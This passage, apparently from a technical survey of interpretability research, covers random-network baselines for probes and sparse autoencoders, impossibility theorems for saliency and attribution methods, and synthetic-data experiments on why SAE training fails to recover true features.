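### The dead salmon

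In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photos. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduced this in the language model BERT with all its weights randomized. Some directions in its activations correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive. A routine correction for multiple tests should remove correlations that weak. A probe that performs far better than chance on an untrained network is harder to deal with.

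The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with random networks rather than with guessing. Make B copies of the network with random weights, run the same method on each, and compute

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

Twenty copies are enough for p to fall just below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

Probes for sentiment easily beat guessing on every layer of trained BERT, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The likely reason is that a random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative. Layers that were indistinguishable from the random copies may still contain the information, but a probe's success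 on them is no evidence that they computed it.

The paper's geography test gave a more favourable result. Probes trained on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. After the embeddings passed through layers with random weights, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was far beyond chance. So the model does build up some geographic information across its layers, but comparing the probes only with guessing would have made the layers' contribution look much larger.

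### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar comparison for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026, first released in January 2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes, including both trained models and models whose parameters they had randomised in several ways. They then scored the latents by *automated interpretation*, in which one language model labels a latent and a second uses only the label to predict which texts will activate the latent.

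In many settings, the SAEs from random networks had interpretation and reconstruction scores similar to those from trained networks. This can happen because a random network preserves enough information about its input to support simple latents, such as one that activates on the word "Tuesday", which are easy to label and predict. Their labels describe the text correctly but don't show what the network learned.

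The two sets of latents could differ despite their similar averages, because latents for single words and latents for abstract ideas could earn the same score. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract the latents are, as well as routinely running random baselines. Their result is evidence against treating a high average interpretation score as proof that an SAE has found a model's concepts, but it doesn't settle whether SAEs find anything more in trained models than in random ones.

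### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder decides when each latent activates and how strongly, and its decoder holds the latents' directions. They built three controls:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder trains as usual.
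- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions start out random, and training may move each one only as long as its cosine similarity with the starting point stays at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and stay fixed, while training sets the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of text. For probing, the team chose the single latent that best separated texts with and without a concept, then predicted the concept from it alone, where guessing scores 0.5. For causal editing, they changed latents to make the model place Paris in Japan, say, while still stating that Parisians speak French. The editing score averages success at making the change and success at leaving other facts alone. These are the scores for one popular SAE design, averaged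 over three training runs:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretation, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.88. With the Frozen Encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

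The paper's abstract reports that the controls "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. This summary is generous because it combines scores from different controls. The probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder, which does badly at editing, and the editing score comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which does badly at probing. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each metric, across two SAE designs and three layers in two models. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of them for probing, 20 for editing and all 30 for variance explained. With only three runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed a real difference.

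Some of the close editing results may also reflect a weak test. An edit that changes nothing leaves all the other facts alone but fails to change the target, so it should score about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one Frozen Decoder failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.500 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The trained SAE had hardly any editing success for the controls to match. The same is probably true of layer 19 of Gemma, where the trained SAE scored 0.512.

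### What the frozen controls still learn

Part of each control is random, but the rest was trained on 500 million tokens and could adapt to the random part. In the Frozen Decoder control, training still sets the encoder's weights, of which there are about 170 million (73,728 latents times 2,304 dimensions). Probing and automated interpretation depend only on when latents activate, which the encoder determines, so the control's probing score of 0.692 is unsurprising.

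The Soft-Frozen Decoder has more freedom than a limit of 0.8 suggests. If r is a latent's random starting direction, training can move it to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. If u points at a real concept, the latent ends up with a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to that concept. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so the latent can lean towards the concept some 29 times more than chance would allow. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to line up exactly with a given concept is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is a good argument against exact recovery, but a latent may not need to line up exactly to be useful for editing. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score dropped only to 0.681, but even that limit permits a similarity of about 0.31.

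For probing and interpretation, the Frozen Encoder is the fairest of the three controls, and there the trained SAE has a clearer lead. But random weights still achieved about 60% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing in the probing test. They were applied to the activations of a trained network, and with 73,728 latents, a few will correlate with a concept by chance.

The team did compare trained SAEs with entirely untrained ones in a side experiment on CLIP, an image model. They judged the latents only by looking at the images that activated them. Some trained latents in two of the four layers looked clearer than the random ones, but many in the other two layers were ambiguous.

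### A shuffled decoder and a random projection

Chanin's May 2026 audit of SAE benchmarks used two controls that allow less learning. The first was a trained SAE for the same layer of Gemma with its decoder shuffled, so that each latent activated as before but had another latent's direction. The second was a random projection, an SAE with random weights and a single threshold tuned to keep as many latents active as in the original (about 125 at a time). The table gives the scores on six benchmarks.

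| Benchmark | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes (probing on more datasets) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL (causal editing) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

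The shuffled decoder passed the two probing benchmarks and automated interpretation, which never use the decoder, but failed the other three, which change or delete latents and measure the effects. The random projection scored lower than the trained SAE on all six. However, Chanin warns that a reader who saw only its probing score of 0.745 could mistake it for a weak but meaningful SAE.

Two of the three benchmarks that detected the shuffled decoder are the ones Chanin advises against for other reasons, such as noise. On Targeted Probe Perturbation, the trained SAE's score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029 across repeated evaluations, so the drop to 0.004 is weak evidence. Only RAVEL, of the six benchmarks, both clearly detected the damage and held up reasonably well in the rest of the audit.

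### Is the metric at fault, or the method?

If a partly random SAE scores as well as a trained one, either training failed to improve the part that was randomised, which would count against SAEs, or the metric doesn't measure that part. Shuffling the decoder shows that the second explanation is correct for probing and automated interpretation, because it ruins a working decoder without changing the scores. A Frozen Decoder's good results on these metrics are therefore not evidence that trained directions are worthless.

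In the revised version of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues draw the same conclusion, calling their findings a critique of current evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The paper's best evidence against the method itself comes from experiments on artificial data with known features, which are covered later. But the random controls remove much of the evidence for SAEs. Researchers had cited high interpretation and probing scores as signs that SAEs find a model's real concepts, and the controls achieve a large part of those scores without finding those concepts.

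Korznikov and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a new SAE design to train the three frozen controls alongside it, with several runs if possible, and to compare the results metric by metric instead of declaring a pass or a fail. Each SAE in their study took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so this is practical for small models. It would also help to add a fully random SAE and to pair each control with a metric that depends on the part it freezes. To test the latents' directions, a researcher should randomise the decoder and measure causal editing. On layer 12 of Gemma, where editing worked, freezing random directions lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.55, and shuffling trained ones lowered it from 0.70 to 0.29. The trained directions evidently matter there, although the Soft-Frozen Decoder's score of 0.73 suggests that roughly right directions work just as well.

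## Proofs that a method must fail

After a failed experiment, a researcher still has to work out which of several assumptions was at fault. A proof that the method must fail narrows this down by deriving the failure from a few stated properties of the method. Any repair that keeps all of those properties will also fail. The proof may still matter little in practice, because some theorems concern the worst possible network, a network with infinitely many layers, or a task that few users have.

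### Saliency rules that pass back only positive values

Randomisation tests had shown that several saliency methods barely respond to a network's upper layers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the reason for one family of them, which includes Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and a common version of LRP. As the score of one class passes back through the layers, each unit divides its share, called relevance, among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. If hᵢ is the activation of unit i in the lower layer and wᵢⱼ is its weight into unit j above, then unit i receives this share of j's relevance:

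Z(i, j) = max(0, wᵢⱼhᵢ) / Σₖ max(0, wₖⱼhₖ)

No entry of Z can be negative. The finished map is the product of one such matrix per layer, applied to the starting score.

Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix, with rows (0.8, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6). The method starts from (1, 0) to explain "cat" and from (0, 1) to explain "dog". One layer down, these become the matrix's two columns, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). Their difference is (0.4, −0.4), and each further layer multiplies it by 0.4. The table shows the first unit's relevance at each layer.

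| Layers passed | Explaining "cat" | Explaining "dog" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.6701 | 0.6598 | 0.0102 |
| 10 | 0.6667 | 0.6666 | 0.0001 |

After ten layers, the explanations of "cat" and "dog" are practically the same.

Something similar happens in a real network, where each layer has a different matrix. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the columns of the product with positive mixtures of the old columns. A positive mixture points between the directions it mixes, so the columns can move closer together but never spread apart. Sixt and colleagues proved that if the matrices approach a limit, their product approaches a rank-one matrix, which has the form cγᵀ. The exceptions are limits with a column of zeros or with two columns at right angles. A rank-one matrix turns any starting vector v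 into c multiplied by the single number γᵀv. The upper layers can then change only the strength or sign of the whole map, which researchers rescale before viewing anyway.

The theorem is about infinitely many layers, so the team also checked how quickly convergence happens, and found that the depth of real networks is enough. In a simulation with layer sizes like those of VGG-16, non-negative matrices converged to a single direction after seven layers, to within the computer's numerical precision. For trained networks, the team fed in two random relevance vectors at the top and compared the results at the bottom. With the positive-only LRP rule, the median cosine similarity was above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network.

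The team also left the network intact and changed only the class to explain. For the methods that converge, the maps for the correct class and a random class had a structural similarity very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. Binder and colleagues' objection to top-down randomisation, that a random upper layer may leave the network's output much the same, doesn't apply to this test. Some overlap between the two maps is legitimate, since both classes may depend on the same part of the photo, but the maps should not be nearly identical.

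### How DeepLIFT escapes

Sixt and colleagues tested one method that modifies backpropagation and still responds to the upper layers. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on an input with those on a reference input, such as a blurred copy, and passes the differences back. It keeps separate totals for positive relevance, r⁺, and negative relevance, r⁻. Leaving out a mask that selects certain units, the rule for the positive total is

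r⁺ (lower layer) = W⁺ᵀ r⁺ + W⁻ᵀ r⁻

where W⁺ and W⁻ hold the layer's positive and negative weights. A negative weight thus turns negative relevance into positive relevance, and the rule for r⁻ works the same way in reverse.

The team then removed this mixing, so that r⁺ passed only through positive weights and r⁻ only through negative ones. The positive total became a chain of non-negative matrices. The negative total in effect did too, because the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries. Both chains converged, as the theorem predicts. Since the experiment changed only the property that causes convergence according to the theorem, it is good evidence that this property is responsible.

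Other researchers had noticed that these maps ignore the class, and had tried repairs without knowing the cause. One version of LRP used a signed rule for the last, fully connected layers and kept a rule favouring positive relevance for the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the upper layers could then make one region of the map brighter than another but couldn't change the details within a region. The problem remained on ResNet-50. Another repair subtracted the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen one, but this didn't reduce the convergence. Adding a little negative relevance everywhere wasn't enough either. Adding more reduced convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisy.

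These methods therefore cannot show why the network chose one class over another unless they give up the positive-only rule that defines them. They may still be useful for more modest purposes. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where a doctor may need only local, low-level features. The theorem doesn't cover every method that fails the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, for example, needs a separate analysis because it discards negative values after each step, which is not multiplication by a fixed matrix.

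### Attributions that add up

Integrated gradients and SHAP became popular partly because their scores satisfy appealing mathematical rules. SHAP scores a feature by how much its actual value changes the output compared with values drawn from a baseline, averaged over combinations of the other features. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that two of these rules together can make the scores useless for some common questions.

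A method is *complete* if its scores φⱼ add up to the difference between the output for the input x and the average output over the baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the baseline

A feature attribution method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on a single feature, feature j gets the same score it would get if the model were j's function alone.

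Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as feature j moves a little from its current value, and decides by applying some rule to the scores. Let specificity be the chance of correctly answering "rises" and sensitivity the chance of correctly answering "falls", each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any rule,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

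A coin toss gives exactly 1. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. It also assumes a class of models rich enough to do anything inside that range and to follow a simple piecewise linear shape outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough.

An example with one feature shows why. If x = 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Suppose one model is f(t) = t, and another rises as 3t until t = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − t. Both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at x, so both get a score of 1, even though near x the first model's output rises and the second's falls. Linearity extends the example to models with many features.

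Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three tasks: deciding whether small changes to a feature affect the output, telling a rejected loan applicant which way to change a feature, and checking whether the output depends on something that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. On the first task, the plain gradient succeeds if the changes are small enough. In the example, the gradient is 1 for one model and −1 for the other.

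A theorem about the least favourable model might not matter for typical ones. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), for example, rests partly on proofs of this kind. It shows that for any number of yes/no features from three up, SHAP gives an irrelevant feature a non-zero score for some function and some input. One unusual function is enough to make that true. Bilodeau and colleagues went further by averaging over a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score disagreed with the true slope between a quarter and half of the time.

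They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. The gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but on the three image datasets every method was close to guessing. The image result is limited evidence about ordinary saliency maps, because the test treated each pixel as a separate feature and changed one at a time, and few people use a map to find out what a single pixel does.

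### Why asking the model again can work better

If the question is how the output changes near x, the user can simply change the input and run the model again. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε when a feature moves by up to δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that trying n random changes never raises a false alarm and detects the effect with probability

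1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a 92% chance. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and the team estimates that ten features require roughly 20,000 trials for a chance above 90%. Repeated queries work because they test the model in the region the user asked about, while a complete score also depends on the model's behavior at the baseline, which may be far away. The speed limit L doesn't explain the difference, because the impossibility theorem still holds for SHAP and integrated gradients when every model satisfies that limit.

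More assumptions about the model can make a failing explanation useful, though. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might predict for other inputs. A gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, since the function may bend sharply just beyond the input being explained. It becomes informative if the model's gradients and curvature are known to be low. Likewise, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Researchers may therefore be able to fix a failing explanation without changing the method, by training a smoother or simpler model or by reporting a guarantee of the model's smoothness along with the explanation.

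Another theorem, proved by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) in *The Attribution Impossibility*, applies when features carry nearly the same information. No ranking can then reflect the model, stay stable across retraining and order every pair of features. For example, a model may rely on income in one training run and on the debt-to-income ratio in the next, so a ranking that always puts the same one first must be wrong about one of the models. The problem seems common, as rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but the averaged scores leave interchangeable features tied and no longer describe any single model.

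### Can training single out one sparse autoencoder?

Theorems about SAEs usually assume that a network stores each concept as a direction, as supporters of SAEs hope. Researchers then work out whether training an SAE would find those directions.

Cui et al. prove that the optimal SAE recovers a network's concepts if they are so sparse that almost every input activates only one. Otherwise concepts can interfere, as in their example of a network that stores three concepts in two dimensions, with the second and third pointing in opposite directions. Strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 produce the activation (0.5, 0.2), because most of the second and third cancel out. The optimal SAE then gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This error is hard to attribute to the SAE, since those strengths would have produced exactly the same activation. SAEs for language models usually keep dozens of latents active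 at once, so the guarantee of recovery probably doesn't apply to them.

The guarantee of a unique answer holds only when there are exactly as many latents as concepts and the encoder and decoder share their weights, even if the concepts are very sparse. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) drop both restrictions. The objective is flawed when there are more latents than concepts, because many solutions bring the reconstruction loss to zero and some recover none of the concepts.

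Training can also fail because the optimiser gets stuck. Suppose two concepts lie at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE's first latent responds equally to both while its second never activates. The SAE reconstructs either concept as (½, ½). Changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower the loss, but changing both together could bring it to zero. Tang and colleagues propose holding some latents to directions the researcher already knows. This improved recovery in their experiments, but it requires having such directions.

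Another theorem locates the problem in the encoder. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that when there are more latents than dimensions, an encoder that makes a single pass cannot recover every possible sparse combination. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) explains that one linear step followed by a simple nonlinearity isn't complex enough to do so. The theorem doesn't rule out such an encoder succeeding on most combinations. It also doesn't cover encoders that take several steps, so switching to one is a possible fix, and researchers have since tried it.

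### Identifying the codes

An SAE's *codes* are the lists of latent activations it produces. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the codes may be undetermined even if training finds the same dictionary every time. For some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well within the limit on active latents but activates different latents on some inputs.

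A small version of their construction has four latents in a plane, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (3, 3) is the sum of the first two directions, each multiplied by 3, or of the other two, each multiplied by about 2.24. If an SAE is only required to keep two latents active, both pairs score equally well. A penalty on total activation would be lower for the second pair, but such penalties also cause absorption.

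This is a worst case. The dictionary in the proof crowds all its directions into a space with only as many dimensions as there are active latents, and a trained SAE confined to so small a space would usually reconstruct badly. Nelson and colleagues therefore also prove a positive theorem. Two SAEs trained separately on the same data will have nearly the same directions and codes, apart from order and sign, if both meet several conditions, of which these are the main ones:

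- Latents that are active on any two inputs, taken together, are nearly independent: (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for some δ below 1. The four directions in the example fail this, because some combinations of them cancel out completely.
- Latents occur in varied combinations, so that each one is the only latent shared by some pair of inputs.
- Within each set of active latents, the strengths vary enough to reveal every direction.
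- Both SAEs reconstruct every input with very little error.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives another positive theorem, which also assumes a limit on how many features each input contains. It shows that the smallest set of features that explains the data can be identified, even when the number of features is unknown.

Proofs can contain mistakes too. After a conference accepted their paper, Nelson and colleagues translated the argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and discovered that their condition on varied strengths was too weak. It guaranteed enough variety among inputs that activate the same latents in one SAE, but the proof required those inputs to share a set of latents in the other SAE as well. They strengthened the condition, and the theorem still holds.

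### Do real networks meet the conditions?

Nelson and colleagues added three changes, one after another, to a standard TopK SAE. They allowed negative activations, penalised latents that overlap when active together, and replaced the one-pass encoder with one that takes five steps. They trained several SAEs of each kind, matched their latents, and measured the overlap between runs as the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either. The real activations came from Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, an image model.

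| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| With negative activations | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

The full set of changes made the codes almost perfectly repeatable on artificial data built from 4,096 random directions. On both real networks, the five-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but the least repeatable codes.

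The real SAEs are far from meeting the theorem's condition on error. With 40 active latents, as in these experiments, the formal statement allows an error of at most about 0.7% of an activation's length, even if every other constant takes its most favourable value. The lowest error on Pythia was about 38%. The condition on independent latents is also unconfirmed. The overlap penalty reduced the average violation on Pythia from 0.183 to 0.114, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest violation. Even repeatable codes wouldn't prove that the SAEs had found true concepts, since two runs could learn the same absorbed "dog" latent.

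Neither theorem therefore settles whether SAEs are fixable on real networks. Because the five-step encoder reconstructs so well, Nelson and colleagues suspect that the optimiser causes most of the remaining instability, but they concede that the SAEs may be too small.

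## Scale, optimiser or objective: experiments on sparse autoencoders

The theorems about SAEs don't settle why training fails on a particular dataset, but a researcher can investigate this with synthetic data. They choose a list of feature directions, add up a few at a time to make artificial activations, and train an SAE on the result. Since they know the true dictionary, they can calculate its loss and compare it with the loss of the dictionary that training found.

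### The loss comparison

Suppose training finds a wrong dictionary, and let L(trained) be its loss. Let L(true) be the loss of the true dictionary with the best encoder the SAE's design allows.

- If L(true) < L(trained), training missed a better answer, so the optimiser failed.
- If L(trained) ≤ L(true), the objective doesn't favour the true answer.

Even when the optimiser has failed, the objective may also be at fault, because some other wrong dictionary may have a lower loss than both the true dictionary and the one training found. The comparison also depends on the encoder. Nelson and colleagues cite work from 2010 in which computing sparse codes well required a specialised recurrent network, even when the dictionary was known. If the true dictionary has a high loss with a one-pass encoder but a low loss with an iterative solver, the encoder is the problem.

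In the earlier example of absorption, the wrong dictionary wins, and adding frequencies shows by how much. Suppose feature A ("animal") is active alone with probability 0.3 and together with feature B ("dog") with probability 0.1, and B is never active alone. As before, both have size 1 and lie at right angles. The expected L1 penalty, leaving out the factor λ, is

separate latents for A and B: 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5

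one latent for A alone, one for the joint case: 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.44

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. An ordinary one-pass encoder can also produce the merged codes exactly. If a and b are the two directions, the first latent computes ReLU((a − b) · x), which is 1 when A occurs alone and 0 when A and B occur together. The second computes ReLU(√2 b · x), which is 0 in the first case and √2 in the second. So neither the encoder nor the optimiser causes the merging. Counting active latents instead of adding up their sizes would still favour the merged dictionary, which uses 0.4 latents per input on average, compared with 0.5 for the true one.

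Dorrell describes absorption as a form of feature splitting, in which a general latent breaks up into specific ones. An "animal" latent, for example, comes to represent only the kinds of animal that don't have their own latent. Tang and colleagues show by construction how an extra latent can cause this. They scale down the encoder of a latent that covers several concepts until the weakest concept no longer activates it, then give that concept its own latent.

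### Too tight a limit on active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, ran the loss comparison with 50 planted features at right angles in 100 dimensions. The features had random correlations, and 11 were active on average. The researchers used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the strongest activations across a batch of inputs, so the average number of active latents can be set directly. Training found the true features when this number was set to 11, but every latent mixed several features when it was set to 5. The objective was at fault in the second case, because the trained SAE had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than an SAE built from the true features and held to the same limit (4.88).

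An SAE with too few active latents has to leave some features out. If "dog" usually occurs with "pet", tilting the "dog" latent towards "pet" recovers, on average, part of what is missing. In a smaller experiment with five features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at the true dictionary and set the limit to 1.8 active latents, when the data had 2 active features. Training moved the SAE away from the true dictionary, and four of the latents each picked up a little of the fifth feature, or a negative amount of it if the two features tended not to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when the limit is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error.

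The optimiser can fail on the same data. When the limit rose gradually from 2 to the correct value of 11, the SAE ended up with many wrong features, although training with a limit of 11 from the start found the right ones. Lowering the limit from 20 to 11 did no harm.

This kind of failure looks fixable, but nobody knows the correct limit for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latent directions as a guide, since it was lowest at the true limit in their artificial data. In SAEs for two small language models, this average rose sharply once the limit fell below about 200, and probing also worked best at around 200. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100 active latents. In one of the models, the average was nearly flat over a wide range of limits, so it is better for ruling out a limit that is far too low than for finding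 the best one.

The result also undermines a standard way of comparing SAE designs, plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents. When that number is below the true one, the plot would rank the correct dictionary behind a wrong one. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) gives an extreme example from a small network that stored 22 features in 8 dimensions. An SAE with 13 active latents had about one thirty-fourth of the reconstruction loss of an SAE with 4, but it recovered 11% of the features, while the SAE with 4 recovered all of them.

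"Recovered" here means that some latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature. This checks only the decoder, and Bal found that even in a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matching latents never activated when their feature was present.

### Thousands of features in a small space

Korznikov and colleagues made the problem much harder by planting 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so no setting was obviously wrong. They compared four designs: TopK, which keeps exactly 20 latents on every input; BatchTopK, which keeps 20 on average; JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each latent; and Matryoshka, a nested design described below.

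When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

In the second dataset, feature frequencies ranged from about 6% of inputs down to 3 in a million. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7–9%, nearly all among the most frequent. Explained variance does not reveal the missing features because rare ones contribute so little to it. Here, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, and the rarer half for less than 1%.

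Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit leaves training less room to find alternative representations. If so, the problem is the looser objectives of the other methods, which permit too many wrong dictionaries. But BatchTopK minimises nearly the same reconstruction error as TopK and could have used the dictionary that TopK found. If that dictionary also has a lower loss under BatchTopK's rule than the one BatchTopK found, the problem is the optimiser. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares recovery with explained variance rather than with the loss of the true dictionary.

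TopK's advantage also depends on its setting. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment with 128 planted features in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% with 20 active latents to 23.4% with 50. Korznikov and colleagues themselves call the advantage an artefact of the simplified data, because on a real model their partly random controls came about as close to TopK as to the other designs. This evidence is weak because some of the same benchmarks also fail to detect a shuffled decoder.

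They also tried a more realistic artificial dataset, from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). It has 16,384 planted features, with correlations between them and about two thirds of them arranged in hierarchies. TopK again did best. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the other three.

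Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their dataset a lower-bound test, meaning that a design that fails on data built so that concepts are straight directions has little hope on a real language model. This reasoning holds only if the artificial data is no harder than the real data in other ways. Korznikov and colleagues' data may well be harder. It has 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, where two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features of size 1 add noise of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 to the score of every inactive latent. An encoder that compared each input with the true directions would score dozens of inactive latents above a typical active one. The same calculation for 160 active features in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions gives noise of about 0.26 and only around five such errors among 73,728 latents. So a design that fails on Korznikov and colleagues' data might still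 work on Gemma, although the calculation assumes that features are independent and equally strong, which real features are not.

### 3,500 training runs without a recovery

The 200 SAEs that neither recovered nor merged Plascencia's nested features covered fewer than half of the 165 planned settings. In the same study, from September 2026, Plascencia tested all 165 with a more common and much faster optimiser, which computes each step from a small batch of data. None of these 3,300 SAEs recovered the full dictionary or merged two features. A third of them could not have recovered all 256 features because they had only 128 latents. But even in the best setting, the SAEs matched an average of only 4.6% of the features.

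Longer training didn't help. In one of the most promising settings, doubling the number of steps raised the median similarity to the true features from 0.727 to 0.729. This was worth checking because some failures do disappear with more training. Bal trained a network with 20 dimensions for 20 features, enough for each feature to have its own. When each feature was present in only 1% of inputs, about 82% of the features seemed to be sharing dimensions after 1,500 steps, but none were after 8,000.

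Plascencia warns against concluding that the SAEs missed the global minimum. The theorem that the best dictionary merges nested features covers two features with ideal codes, whereas these SAEs had 256 features and a one-pass encoder. The study also gives no loss for the true dictionary, though it is easy to calculate for perfect codes. In the setting used for the longer training, λ was 0.003 and an input contained 6.06 active features on average, with a mean size of 1.5. The true dictionary with perfect codes would therefore have a loss of 0.003 × 6.06 × 1.5 ≈ 0.027, all of it from the sparsity penalty. If the trained SAEs have a higher total loss than that, a better solution exists, though perhaps not one that a one-pass encoder can reach. To test the optimiser alone, a researcher would fix the true directions, train only the encoder, and see whether the loss ends up lower than that of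 the original SAEs.

The runs also provide little evidence about absorption, because merging features had little benefit on this data. The more specific feature of each nested pair occurred in only one input in 1,024. Even when every feature belonged to such a pair, merging could have lowered the expected penalty by less than 2%, compared with 12% in the example of A and B.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) separates the encoder from the dictionary more directly, by varying one while holding the other fixed in controlled experiments on planted features. Replacing the SAE's encoder with an iterative solver did not close the gap to the true dictionary. Both parts were faulty, but the dictionary was the main limit, since no encoder can make up for wrong directions. A classical method that learns its dictionary with an iterative solver had the same weakness. On that data, at least, the better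 encoders suggested by the theorems would not be enough.

### Do larger dictionaries help?

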